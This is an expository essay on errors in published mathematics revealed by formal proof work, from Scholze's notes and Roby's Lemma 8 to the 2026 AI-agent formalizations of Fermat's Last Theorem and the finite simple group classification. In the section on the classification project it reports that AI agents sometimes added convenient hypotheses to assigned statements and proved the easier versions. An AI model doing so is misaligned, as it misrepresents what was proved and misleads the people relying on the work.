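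The proof has to choose an actual member of the class. It can usually settle for one whose size is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times the quotient norm, for some small positive $\varepsilon$. In the example, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ permits the member of size 1.01. This fails if the quotient norm is 0, since $1.05 \times 0$ is still 0. Suppose $M'$ is the real numbers and $M$ the rational numbers. The class of $\sqrt{2}$ contains

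- $\sqrt{2} - 1.4 \approx 0.0142$,
- $\sqrt{2} - 1.41 \approx 0.0042$,
- $\sqrt{2} - 1.414 \approx 0.0002$,

and so on, so its quotient norm is 0. But $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, so the class does not contain 0, and no choice of $\varepsilon$ helps. The groups in the notes are complete, unlike the rationals, but the image of one inside another can have the same kind of hole.

Where the factor $1 + \varepsilon$ is available, it still changes the constants, and a hundred successive losses of 1% multiply a bound by 2.7. The simplest case of Proposition 9.6, which drives the main induction, shows why this matters. Leaving out the scales, the proof arrives at

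$$\|x\| \le k\eta\,\|x\| + kH\,\|d'x\|,$$

where $d'$ is the map along the first row of a grid of groups, $H$ is a fixed bound, and $\eta$ is a small number chosen once $k$ is known. With $\eta = 1/(2k)$, the first term on the right is half of $\|x\|$. Subtracting it from both sides and doubling gives $\|x\| \le 2kH\,\|d'x\|$, which is the bound the proof needs. A 1% increase in $k$ after the choice of $\eta$ would do little harm, raising the 2 in this bound to about 2.04. But if accumulated losses had doubled $k$, the first term would be $\|x\|$ itself. The inequality would then hold for every $x$ and prove nothing.

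Choosing a smaller $\eta$ helps only if $k$ does not grow as a result. The full proof fixes $k$ first, then $\eta$, and then a whole number $N$ large enough to make a certain map smaller than $\eta$. If a repair had made $k$ depend on $N$, the argument would have been circular.

*Lectures on Analytic Geometry*, as posted in 2025, repairs the zero case by moving to a smaller scale, where a sequence of better and better approximations converges to an exact solution. It then chooses $\varepsilon$ so that $(k^3 + k)(1 + \varepsilon) \le k^3 + k + 1$. For $k = 2$ the condition is $10(1 + \varepsilon) \le 11$, so any $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1 works.

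The Lean community's *Some normed homological algebra*, a chapter of the project's blueprint, takes another route. It allows an added error in place of a multiplied one and requires only

$$\| x|_c - dy \| \le K\,\| dx \| + \varepsilon$$

for every positive $\varepsilon$, where $K$ is a separate constant for the size of the error. This condition, "weak exactness", causes no trouble when a norm is 0. For complete groups, the blueprint proves that the original condition follows from the weak one if $k$ becomes $k^2$ and $K$ increases slightly.

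Scholze also reported an issue with the third hypothesis of Proposition 9.6 (he called the proposition Lemma 9.6). The proposition bounds the first row of the grid of groups, given bounds for the columns and the other rows. Under the third hypothesis, the map from the first row to the second, after a correction whose size is controlled by $H$, must send every $x$ to something of size at most $\eta\|x\|$. The result may depend only on the restriction of $x$ to a much smaller scale. The inequality with $\eta$ above comes from this hypothesis, so a mistake here would directly affect the constants. Scholze did not explain what had been wrong, but said it "could quickly be corrected". He added that the proof "walks a fine line" and might have collapsed if some step had needed quite different constants.

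The last item he named was some imprecision around Proposition 8.17, which is about completing groups, meaning adding the missing limits, as in going from the rationals to the reals. If every element that maps to zero comes from an element at most $C$ times its size, then the same is true after completion with $C + \varepsilon$ in place of $C$. The extra $\varepsilon$ is there because the proof writes a limit as an infinite sum, and the sizes of the pieces can add up to slightly more than the size of the whole. For example, if $C = 2$ and the pieces of an element of size 1 have total size 1.005, the bound is 2.01 instead of 2.

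The statement of Proposition 8.17 in the notes posted in 2025 still contains two slips. It omits the condition that the element maps to zero, and it has $\hat{d}_1$ instead of $\hat{d}_0$. The proof deals with the correct elements, and the blueprint states the result correctly. Scholze may have had other imprecisions in mind.

Nobody published a count of the errors. Commelin's slides record that some lemmas changed in their statements as well as their proofs, but not whether the old statements were false. Some apparent errors were the formalizers' own. In *truncation* (Commelin, 2021), a discussion from March 2021, Commelin could not make the induction step of Proposition 9.6 work because he had lost a hypothesis from the notes while splitting the argument across four Lean files.

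### Gains besides certainty

The notes relied on Breen–Deligne resolutions, which replace a group $A$ with a sequence of simpler groups built from copies of $A$. Proving that these resolutions exist requires results from homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. Commelin found that the argument needs only some of their properties, and that an explicit construction has those properties. The Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* update identifies a classical example, MacLane's $Q'$ construction. This construction begins with formal sums of elements of $A$ and uses the expressions $[a + b] - [a] - [b]$ to recover the group's addition. *breen deligne lemma* (Commelin, 2021) sketches a proof, worked out with some help from Scholze, that the substitute suffices for condensed groups without torsion. That is, if all the Ext groups computed from the $Q'$ construction vanish, so do those of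 the original group. The contributors knew of no earlier publication of this lemma.

The new construction also removed an obstacle to calculating the constants, since the Breen–Deligne resolution had been the only ingredient without ready-made bounds. Question 9.9 in the notes is whether the constants can be made explicit, and Commelin lists an answer among the project's results. A rough estimate in the notes suggests that $k$ grows doubly exponentially with the position in the sequence.

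Scholze also learned why his proof worked. In 2020 he had not understood why it had to move from the real numbers to Laurent series, sums of powers of a symbol $T$ with whole-number coefficients. He found the explanation while the team was formalizing convex geometry for one of the lemmas. When $p' < 1$, the measures of size at most 1 do not form a convex set. For example, when $p' = 1/2$ and the underlying set has two points, the measures $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have size 1, but their midpoint $(1/2, 1/2)$ has size $\sqrt{1/2} + \sqrt{1/2} \approx 1.41$.

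Let $T$ stand for $1/2$ and give $T^n$ the size $r^n$, where $r = (1/2)^{p'} \approx 0.71$. Then $T^2$ stands for $1/4$ and has size $1/2$, the same as $\sqrt{1/4}$. But $2T^2$ has size 1, even though the number it stands for, $1/2$, has size only 0.71. In the Laurent series, size grows in proportion to the coefficient, which turns a non-convex problem into a convex one. In *liquid tensor experiment* (Commelin, 2021), another of the project's discussions, Commelin quotes Scholze's comparison with travel. Driving time is roughly proportional to distance, whereas a trip by bus, train and plane uses a different means of transport at each scale.

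Scholze had hoped that this picture would connect his argument to methods that analysts already used. In the same March 2021 discussion, he noted that Terence Tao, a leading analyst, did not seem to know the method. Scholze found this "genuinely confusing" and joked that a fatal mistake was therefore about ten times more likely. Two months later, the formal proof of Theorem 9.4 ruled out such a mistake in that part of the argument.

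## False statements in papers that others relied on

Formalization revealed gaps in the Kepler proof and imprecisions in Scholze's notes, but it overturned neither theorem. In 2014, a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics discussed whether anyone had found a significant error by formalizing a proof, and nobody seemed to have an example. Timothy Chow reopened the question in January 2020, after users of the website MathOverflow had posted cases he found convincing. Paulson (2020) replied with another in *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*. Some of the published statements in these cases were false, while others were true but had faulty proofs.

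### The Morse lemma

Sébastien Gouëzel found an error while formalizing the theory of hyperbolic spaces in Isabelle. Triangles in these spaces are thin, meaning that when shortest paths join three points, every point on one path lies within a fixed distance $\delta$ of at least one of the other two. In a tree-shaped network, where only one route connects any two points, $\delta$ is 0. In the flat plane, no single $\delta$ works for all triangles.

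The Morse lemma concerns paths that are nearly as short as possible. A path $f$ is a $(\lambda, C)$-quasi-geodesic if

$$\frac{|s-t|}{\lambda} - C \;\le\; d(f(s), f(t)) \;\le\; \lambda|s-t| + C$$

for all times $s$ and $t$. In the plane, such a path can stray as far as you like from the direct route. Walking $L$ kilometres east and then $L$ kilometres north satisfies the condition with $\lambda = \sqrt 2$ and $C = 0$, yet the corner is $L/\sqrt 2$ kilometres from the straight line. In a hyperbolic space, the path has to stay within some distance of the shortest one, and that distance depends on $\lambda$, $C$ and $\delta$ but not on the length of the walk.

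In 2013 Vladimir Shchur published a bound on this distance that grows like $\lambda^2$, with an example to show that no slower growth is possible. Gouëzel found a gap in the proof, but the theorem was true. In 2019 he and Shchur published a new proof in the *Journal of Functional Analysis*, where the original had appeared, under the title *A corrected quantitative version of the Morse lemma*. The new proof gives the bound $92\lambda^2(C+\delta)$, and Gouëzel checked it in Isabelle.

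### The quantum prisoner's dilemma

Paulson's example was "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies", a 1999 letter by Jens Eisert, Martin Wilkens and Maciej Lewenstein, which other authors had by then cited nearly a thousand times. Anthony Bordg, a postdoc of Paulson's, and Yijun He reported the error in 2019.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player 0. In the quantum version, Alice and Bob each receive one of a pair of entangled particles and apply an operation to it:

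$$U(\theta,\varphi) = \begin{pmatrix} e^{i\varphi}\cos(\theta/2) & \sin(\theta/2) \\ -\sin(\theta/2) & e^{-i\varphi}\cos(\theta/2)\end{pmatrix}.$$

A measurement then assigns each player "cooperate" or "defect". $U(0,0)$ is ordinary cooperation and $U(\pi,0)$ is ordinary defection. In the "unfair" version of the game, Alice can choose any $\varphi$ from 0 to $\pi/2$, while Bob must keep $\varphi = 0$, which counts as classical play in the letter.

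Eisert and colleagues claimed that Alice has a "miracle move", $U(\pi/2, \pi/2)$, that earns her at least 3 points on average whatever $\theta$ Bob picks, and leaves Bob with at most half a point. The calculation is short enough to do by hand. When the particles are fully entangled, only two outcomes are possible. Alice alone defects with probability $(1-\sin\theta)/2$, and both defect with probability $(1+\sin\theta)/2$. Alice's average is

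$$5\cdot\frac{1-\sin\theta}{2} + 1\cdot\frac{1+\sin\theta}{2} = 3 - 2\sin\theta,$$

and Bob's is $(1+\sin\theta)/2$. The claim is right if Bob simply cooperates ($\theta = 0$) or defects ($\theta = \pi$), since Alice then gets exactly 3 and Bob gets half a point. It is also right if Bob tosses a coin to choose between the two. But at $\theta = \pi/2$ both players get 1, the same as if they had both defected in the ordinary game. Bob therefore has a good answer to the miracle move, and it is the best reply available to him.

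Both bounds in the letter do hold for the move $U(\pi/2, -\pi/2)$, which gives Alice $3 + 2\sin\theta$ and Bob $(1-\sin\theta)/2$. The rules of the game exclude this move because its $\varphi$ is negative. A wrong sign in the original calculation is therefore a plausible explanation, though only a guess.

The claim about the miracle move was false as stated. The error does not affect the letter's better-known result, that quantum moves can let two players escape the dilemma when both may use them, because the argument for that result does not involve the miracle move.

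### A theorem about voting by lottery

In a discussion with Paulson and colleagues on the Isabelle users' mailing list about errors that formalization had exposed, Manuel Eberl gave an example from economics in which the proof "could not be easily repaired". It came from a 2016 paper in *Economics Letters* by Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Warut Suksompong.

The paper is about voting rules that may use a lottery. One such rule, random dictatorship, picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite option. If nobody ranks two options equally, this rule is efficient, meaning that no other lottery would be better for some voters and worse for none. It also gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. If voters can rank options equally, a voter may have several favourites, so the rule needs extending. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong argued that no extension keeps both properties.

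The mistake was in extending the result from a small election to larger ones. The standard method turns a rule for, say, ten voters into a rule for four by adding six imaginary voters who are indifferent between all the options. If the large rule is efficient and safe from misreporting, so is the small one. But the small rule need not extend random dictatorship, even if the large one does. The large rule has to agree with random dictatorship only when every voter has a strict ranking, and the six imaginary voters don't have one. This method therefore doesn't carry the impossibility result from four voters to ten.

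The solution, in Eberl's words, was "to prove a stronger statement with a much more complicated proof". The stronger theorem does not involve random dictatorship. It says that with at least four voters and four options, no rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike can also have both properties. Adding indifferent voters preserves this equal treatment, so the step to larger elections now works. The base case, with four voters and four options, was much harder to prove. Brandl, Brandt and Christian Geist proved it using an automated solver, and Eberl turned the solver's output into a structured Isabelle proof that includes the step to larger elections.

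The original conclusion therefore still held, as a special case of the new one. The error lasted only months because the same research community was already working on a computer proof of a related result.

Like Paulson, Eberl expected almost any formalization to turn up small faults, and he noted that people who find them usually publish nothing. Even for less trivial mistakes, he found that the original authors answered a polite email about half the time. Published corrections therefore cover a small and unrepresentative sample of the errors formalizers find.

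### Roby's Lemma 8

An error that came to light in 2024 had been in print for almost sixty years, in a paper underlying a large part of modern number theory. Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean had begun, and Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalizing some of the background. They needed a construction that Norbert Roby had published in 1965. (Some accounts date the paper to 1976.)

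The construction concerns divided powers, which imitate the expression $x^n/n!$ in settings where division by $n!$ may be impossible. A divided power structure on an ideal, a part of a ring that absorbs multiplication, consists of functions $\gamma_0, \gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ that obey the same rules as $x^n/n!$. One of them is

$$\gamma_m(x)\,\gamma_n(x) = \binom{m+n}{m}\gamma_{m+n}(x).$$

The ordinary formula $x^n/n!$ sometimes works without any special construction. In the 3-adic integers, for example, 3 has no inverse but 2 does, so $3^3/3! = 9/2$ is still a 3-adic integer.

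Roby wanted to attach divided powers to any module $M$ over any commutative ring $R$. (A module is like a vector space whose scalars come from a ring.) For each $x$ in $M$ and each $n$, he introduced a symbol $x^{[n]}$ to stand for $x^n/n!$, and imposed the relations that $x^n/n!$ satisfies. This gives a ring $\Gamma_R(M)$. Roby's theorem is that the ideal generated by the symbols with $n > 0$ has exactly one divided power structure in which $\gamma_n(x^{[1]}) = x^{[n]}$.

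At most one can exist, because the rules determine the value of $\gamma_n$ on every element. Existence is harder to prove because the same element can be written in many ways, and all of them have to give the same value.

As Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, explain, the error is in the proof of Lemma 8, where Roby moved from a ring $R$ to another ring $S$ and misquoted a theorem of his own. In 1963 he had proved that

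$$S \otimes_R \Gamma_R(M) \;\cong\; \Gamma_S(S \otimes_R M),$$

where $S \otimes_R M$ is the module obtained from $M$ by allowing scalars from $S$. In 1965 he wrote $\Gamma_S(M)$ on the right. He then used this formula to give $\Gamma_S(M)$ a divided power structure inherited from $\Gamma_R(M)$.

The misquoted formula fails when $R$ is the real numbers and $S$ and $M$ are both the complex numbers. Both sides split into pieces of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the degree-1 piece of $\Gamma_R(M)$ is a copy of $M$. The degree-1 piece of the left-hand side is therefore $\mathbb{C} \otimes_{\mathbb{R}} \mathbb{C}$, which has dimension 2 over the complex numbers, while that of the misquoted right-hand side is $\mathbb{C}$, which has dimension 1.

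Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández call Roby's proof "slightly inaccurate". Buzzard wrote that Lemma 8 itself "seems to be false", according to a list of published errors that the cryptographer Bernstein maintains in *Proof errors*. The two judgements are compatible because the theorem that Lemma 8 was meant to support is true.

### Why experts expected the theory to survive

Pierre Berthelot built crystalline cohomology on Roby's construction in the 1970s. The theory became a standard tool for studying equations modulo a prime, and it is used in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Strictly speaking, a false step in Roby's proof put the theory and the proofs that used it in doubt.

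Buzzard wrote on his blog in December 2024 that he had never believed crystalline cohomology was in danger. Mathematicians had used it so heavily since the 1970s that a real problem would have shown up long before, and the experts he consulted agreed. Heavy use is good evidence that the theory is sound because people apply it to examples they can also compute by other methods. It is much weaker evidence that any particular proof is right, since people can apply the theory without reading Roby's paper.

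There was also more direct support. Roby himself published another proof in 1968, and Berthelot and Arthur Ogus sketched a third in the appendix to a 1978 book. Bernstein notes that Buzzard mentioned errors in that appendix as well, but Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández found that its argument avoids Roby's mistake. They follow the same principle in Lean, which is to start where division is possible and work back:

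1. Choose a ring $S$ of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, with enough variables that $S$ maps onto $R$. Let $F$ be the field of fractions of $S$, and let $L$ be a module over $S$ that has a basis and maps onto $M$.
2. Over $F$, dividing by $n!$ is allowed, so $\gamma_n(x) = x^n/n!$ is a divided power structure.
3. Because $L$ has a basis, $\Gamma_S(L)$ sits inside the corresponding ring over $F$. The values of $\gamma_n$ on its ideal stay in that ideal, so the structure restricts to it.
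4. Carry the structure down to $\Gamma_R(M)$ by passing to quotients, after checking that the elements that become zero do not interfere with it.

The Lean version of this argument takes about 900 lines. When Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández described it in 2025, it still assumed as an axiom that a basis of $L$ gives an explicit basis of $\Gamma_S(L)$. They had not finished formalizing this result, but Roby had proved it in 1963, so mathematicians regarded the theorem as safe well before Lean had a complete proof.

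The project also shows how a symbol like $S \otimes_R$ can go missing. Authors in this area routinely treat objects as equal when there is an obvious way to match them up. Roby's 1963 paper puts an equals sign between two rings that are only isomorphic, calling the isomorphism obvious without writing it down. That step is harmless, but Lean rejects the equals sign and requires an explicit map. The formalization also exposed a problem in Roby's definition of a polynomial law, which refers to all commutative algebras over $R$. No set contains all of them, for the same reason that no set contains all sets. Restricting the definition and proving that nothing is lost took about 200 lines. Roby had an alternative definition that avoids the difficulty, so again no theorem was lost.

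### The 2026 formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard's project had funding until 2029 and in that time aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s. In August 2026, AI agents completed a formal proof first. Anthropic ran dozens of copies of its model Claude in parallel, and they wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities.

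The argument is Wiles and Taylor's original one, as Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor set it out in 1995. A solution of $a^p + b^p = c^p$ would yield a cubic equation called a Frey curve. The proof shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function of a complex variable. A theorem of Ken Ribet then produces a modular form of a kind that does not exist. Buzzard pointed out in *FLT*, on Xena, that his own project uses a more modern proof.

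Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of what they had already proved. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps every statement in a graph showing which results depend on which. It checked each proof separately, assuming that the results the proof depended on were correct. The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems and built them as a single project that uses only Lean's three standard axioms, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. A second kernel accepted every declaration, and a comparison tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one.

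The proof does not rely on any result from the literature without checking it, so Fermat's Last Theorem no longer depends on anyone's repair of Roby's lemma. The general theory of crystalline cohomology does not have the same guarantee. Anthropic's agents proved results such as Ribet's theorem only in the special cases they needed, and the documentation warns against citing these proofs as formalizations of the general theorems.

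Anthropic reported no error in the published proof, and the false statements it describes were the agents' own. Before starting work on a statement, the agents usually had other agents check that it was true. On the last evening, one agent found that a lemma it had approved was wrong. The lemma concerned maps $f$ and $g$ into a geometric object whose points can be added, and the agent had reasoned that if $r$ times $f$ equals $r$ times $g$, then $f = g$. On a clock, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. The conclusion would have followed if the maps respected addition, but the lemma did not assume this. The kernel would have rejected any proof of the lemma anyway, so catching the error early only saved effort.

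An agent's calculation contradicted a proposition in Ribet's 1990 paper, but the proposition was correct. When the agent rechecked its work, it found that it had overlooked a twist in how one of the maps acts.

As with the Kepler proof, the finished formalization reveals little about errors in the original papers, because the agents could depart from the printed argument. Anthropic removed the agents' comments from the published files because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, and there may never have been a list of misprints and gaps like the one Hales compiled. The result did not change Buzzard's view of the theorem. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he puts his confidence in Wiles's proof at 99.9% and says the formalization "adds nothing" to the mathematics. But he was impressed that AI could now formalize thousands of pages of research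 in days, which makes it realistic to check the rest of the literature for errors.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In June 2026, Fortune magazine reported that AI had found a "broken proof" that economists had taught for fifty years. Axiom Math, a company that uses AI to write proofs in Lean, had flagged a problem with Robert Aumann's 1976 proof while building a library of formalized economics.

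Under Aumann's theorem, if two people start with the same probabilities and their later estimates of some event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two received different information. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree if those estimates are not common knowledge. Suppose there are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and the event is "1 or 4". Alice can tell only whether the state is in $\{1,2\}$ or $\{3,4\}$, while Bob can tell only whether it is in $\{1,2,3\}$ or is 4. If the true state is 1, Alice's estimate of the event's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's estimate. But Bob cannot rule out state 3, in which Alice would not know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1. Bob therefore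 does not know that Alice knows his estimate, so it is not common knowledge.

The central argument is short and uses the smallest set of states that contains the true state and, for each state in the set, every state that Alice or Bob cannot distinguish from it. If Alice's estimate is common knowledge, it has the same value $q$ in every piece into which her information divides this set. The probability of the event in the whole set is an average of those values, so it is also $q$. By the same reasoning, Bob's estimate equals this probability, so the two estimates agree.

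Axiom flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but not proved, according to Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026). This is not an error in the same sense as the claim about the miracle move. If the assumption is a condition of the theorem, the proof is complete for every case that meets it. If it is a true claim that the proof needs, the proof has a gap. Scott Kominers, a Harvard economist who has taught the theorem dozens of times, asked colleagues about the assumption. They found it reasonable and presumed that Aumann had known it was true. "Broken" is the wrong word for the proof, but writing out the missing argument is still worthwhile because so many later results build on the theorem.

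Aumann's theorem and Shchur's, which was true all along, are poor examples of a saying among Lean users that a proof is wrong if it cannot be formalized. Carina Hong, Axiom's chief executive, told Fortune about the saying.

### Voevodsky's explanation

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, thought hard about why errors like these go unnoticed for so long, because he had made two himself, neither of which was found through formalization.

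The first false statement was in Vladimir Voevodsky's work with Mikhail Kapranov, which Nautilus dates to 1990. About seven years later, Carlos Simpson produced a counterexample to one of its main results. Simpson did not say which step of the proof was wrong, and Voevodsky was sure that Simpson was mistaken. According to *Proofs of false statements*, Voevodsky believed this until 2013, when he found the error in his own paper.

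The second error was in Voevodsky's 1993 paper on motivic cohomology, the field in which he made his name. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used its results. While lecturing on the material in 1999–2000, Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was false. The mathematician Pierre Deligne was taking notes at the lectures and checking every step. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for the applications.

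In a 2014 essay, Voevodsky wrote that a technical argument by a trusted author is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments already known to be correct. This description fits Roby's Lemma 8 closely. Roby was the authority on divided powers, the proof was technical, and the misquoted formula differed from a correct one by one missing factor. The description fits the quantum game less well. Any of the letter's readers could have worked out $3 - 2\sin\theta$ in an afternoon, so the difficulty of checking cannot have stopped them. Formalizing the letter gave Bordg and He a reason to do the calculation.

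Trust also slowed the response to objections. Simpson's counterexample was public for about fifteen years before Voevodsky accepted it, because each believed his own argument and neither had found an error in the other's. The experience helped turn Voevodsky towards proof assistants, and he spent much of his later career developing foundations for mathematics that would make them easier to use.

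## The classification of finite simple groups

Voevodsky's remark about technical arguments that hardly anyone checks fits the classification of finite simple groups better than almost any other theorem. Its proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026, Axiom Math, the company that had flagged the assumption in Aumann's proof, announced a complete formal proof in Lean. The theorem is true, but the project found false statements in the published work, including one in the proof of a theorem that the classification depends on.

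### Simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine to give another in the collection and each has an inverse. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of the rotations that leave a cube looking the same. There are 24 because any of the six faces can end up on top, in any of four orientations.

Many groups can be broken down into smaller ones. Each rotation of the cube rearranges its four long diagonals, and every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes. The 12 even rotations form a group, and the two classes, even and odd, form another group with two elements. A subgroup that lets us break down a group this way is called normal. The group of even rotations can be broken down further, and the process ends with groups of 2, 3, 2 and 2 elements. The product of these sizes is 24, the number of rotations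 of the cube.

A simple group is a group whose only normal subgroups are the whole group and the identity. The 60 rotations of a regular icosahedron form one. Every way of breaking a finite group down into simple groups gives the same simple groups, much as a whole number always has the same prime factors.

According to the classification, every finite simple group belongs to this list:

- the cyclic groups of prime order, such as the rotations of a regular seven-sided polygon
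- the alternating groups, which consist of the even rearrangements of five or more objects
- sixteen infinite families of groups "of Lie type", built mostly from matrices over finite number systems
- 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no family.

Émile Mathieu found the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and Zvonimir Janko found the next in 1965. The largest, the Monster, has about $8 \times 10^{53}$ elements. These groups were hard to construct, but much of the difficulty of the classification lies in proving that there are no others. Ronald Solomon, who worked on the classification, told Plus that chemists need not prove they have found every element, but that "a lot of us will be somewhat embarrassed" if someone discovers a new finite simple group.

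### The quasithin gap

Daniel Gorenstein, who had drawn up a 16-step programme for the classification in 1972, announced in 1983 that it was complete, but the part on quasithin groups was still unproved. These groups roughly resemble small matrix groups over number systems where $1 + 1 = 0$. Geoffrey Mason had written a long manuscript about them but never finished or published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied a 1,221-page proof in 2004. A further correction to the classification followed in 2008, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press.

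The flaw in the classification proof was a gap by the definition used for the Kepler proof, because the claim was true but its justification was missing. The repair was much longer than the thirteen pages needed for Kepler. For two decades, the many people who cited the classification relied on a theorem without a complete proof.

Besides its length, the proof caused worry because it was scattered over decades of journals, with changing notation and with conditions left unstated because specialists knew them. Those specialists were also growing old. Gorenstein died in 1992, and in 2015 Scientific American described Inna Capdeboscq, then 44, as one of the few younger researchers to have studied the proof in depth. *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021) treats the classification as a test case for the philosophical question of how a community can know a theorem through a proof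 divided among its members.

Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon had meanwhile begun a second-generation proof, a series of books meant to set out the whole argument in one place. Rewriting helps but does not remove every error. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues thank 18 people in *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* for finding mistakes in the books, including John Thompson, whose work made the classification possible. The first entry in the list, which was last updated in 2022, corrects a reference to the wrong textbook.

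### The odd order theorem

In 1963 Thompson and Walter Feit published a 255-page proof that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which means that all its simple pieces are cyclic of prime order. Every other finite simple group therefore has an even number of elements, and so contains an involution, an element that undoes itself, as a half-turn does. Richard Brauer had proposed in 1954 to identify simple groups through the elements that commute with an involution, and Feit and Thompson's theorem guaranteed that these other groups would always have an involution to start from.

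Georges Gonthier's team completed a formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem in Coq in 2012, after more than six years of work, as Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* reports. The team worked from two books that each rewrote half of the argument, one by Helmut Bender and George Glauberman and the other by Thomas Peterfalvi, rather than from the 1963 paper. Specialists had also had more than forty years to go over the argument before the formalization began, so the formal proof reveals little about errors in the original 255 pages.

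According to Reservoir's *odd-order*, Yawara Ishida finished the first Lean proof of the theorem in July 2026. Ishida also worked from textbooks. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) lists them, including the same two books.

A group based mainly at Tsinghua University went further toward the classification. Between January and August 2026, its system of AI agents, FormaTheoria, formalized the odd order theorem and three later theorems about involutions. The agents worked from 15 books and papers totaling 1,037 pages. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that they had to reconcile conflicting definitions in two classic sources and correct an oversight that had survived for years. The other faults were wrong symbols, shifted subscripts and misplaced factors, which are mostly slips.

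Yuan Zhou, a member of the Tsinghua group, said in early September that a formal proof of the whole classification was still a very long way off. Axiom announced such a proof less than eight weeks later.

### Twenty-four days

Axiom's staff began on 1 October 2026 by turning the literature into a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Dozens of AI agents then claimed tasks, broke them into smaller ones and wrote the proofs, while mathematicians dealt with the worst obstacles. On 10 October the agents finished proving that the Monster is simple. On 13 October they completed only one milestone because the remaining tasks contained many hidden, unsolved smaller ones. The staff had to divide the work more finely.

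The agents sometimes added a convenient hypothesis to a statement they were asked to prove, then proved the easier version. Lean correctly accepted these proofs, but nobody had shown that the added hypotheses held. Axiom deleted tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions. Human authors tend to make the opposite mistake of leaving out a hypothesis they need.

The finished proof has 43.1 million lines and 2.05 million declarations. About 1.2 million of those lines came from Qiuzhen-CFSG, a library that apparently grew out of the Tsinghua work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes the finished proof as following the first-generation proof (the original articles and the 2004 work on quasithin groups). The finished proof contains no "sorry" and uses only standard axioms.

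A reader still has to check the statement. This is easy for the odd order theorem. *FormaTheoria* (2026) points out that the theorem's statement needs only a finite group, the parity of its size and the notion of solvability, all of which are in Mathlib. The classification's statement takes much longer to check because it refers to every group on the list, so someone had to define sixteen families and 26 individual groups in Lean. A mistake in any of those definitions could make the formal statement differ from the intended theorem. The public repository lists its review status as self-assessed. Two weeks after the announcement, Buzzard advised readers on Xena to run some tests on any AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

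### Counting the errors

Axiom writes that most of the problems were minor, "such as typographical errors, errors in tables, or dropped hypotheses", but that 34 "noteworthy deviations from the published record" needed to be resolved. Press reports describe the 34 differently. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the agents logged hundreds of anomalies and describes the 34 as major logical deviations. 机器之心 says the 34 include slips, missing conditions, and steps that had to be derived again. Самойлова's *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики* (2026) says they include statements with counterexamples.

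The "hundreds" are everything the agents noted, and the 34 are the items Axiom considered worth singling out. Neither is a count of false lemmas. A lemma with a dropped hypothesis is false as published, even if any specialist would supply the missing words, but Axiom classes dropped hypotheses as minor problems. The 34 therefore probably leave out some false lemmas, and they may include items that are not false lemmas.

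These numbers also don't give a reliable error rate. Thirty-four in 15,000 pages is about one per 440 pages. Even 1,000 anomalies would be one per 15 pages, whereas the published errata for the Kepler proof come to one per six pages. But Hales was correcting a single text from beginning to end. Axiom's agents took what they needed from a large literature, so they would not have found an error in a passage they didn't use. Cureton and colleagues show that the initial plan drew on 139 works, although the finished project cites 715.

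One of the 34 was a false lemma in Aschbacher and Smith's 1,221-page work on quasithin groups, which closed the most famous gap in the classification. The error went unnoticed for 22 years. The lemma states that two quantities are equal. An agent found that this fails for $SL_2(5)$, the group of 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 whose entries are whole numbers modulo 5. There, one of the quantities is 1, but the lemma requires it to be 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality makes the lemma true, but a later argument had used the equation, so the team also had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the cases the weaker lemma no longer covered.

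### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most serious problem was in a 1986 paper by John Walter. It concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which deals with an obstacle to Brauer's strategy.

For an involution $t$ in a group $G$, the centralizer $C_G(t)$ consists of all the elements that commute with $t$. Let $O(G)$ be the largest normal subgroup of $G$ with an odd number of elements. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, gives the definition: $G$ is unbalanced if, for some involution $t$,

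$$O(C_G(t)) \not\subseteq O(G).$$

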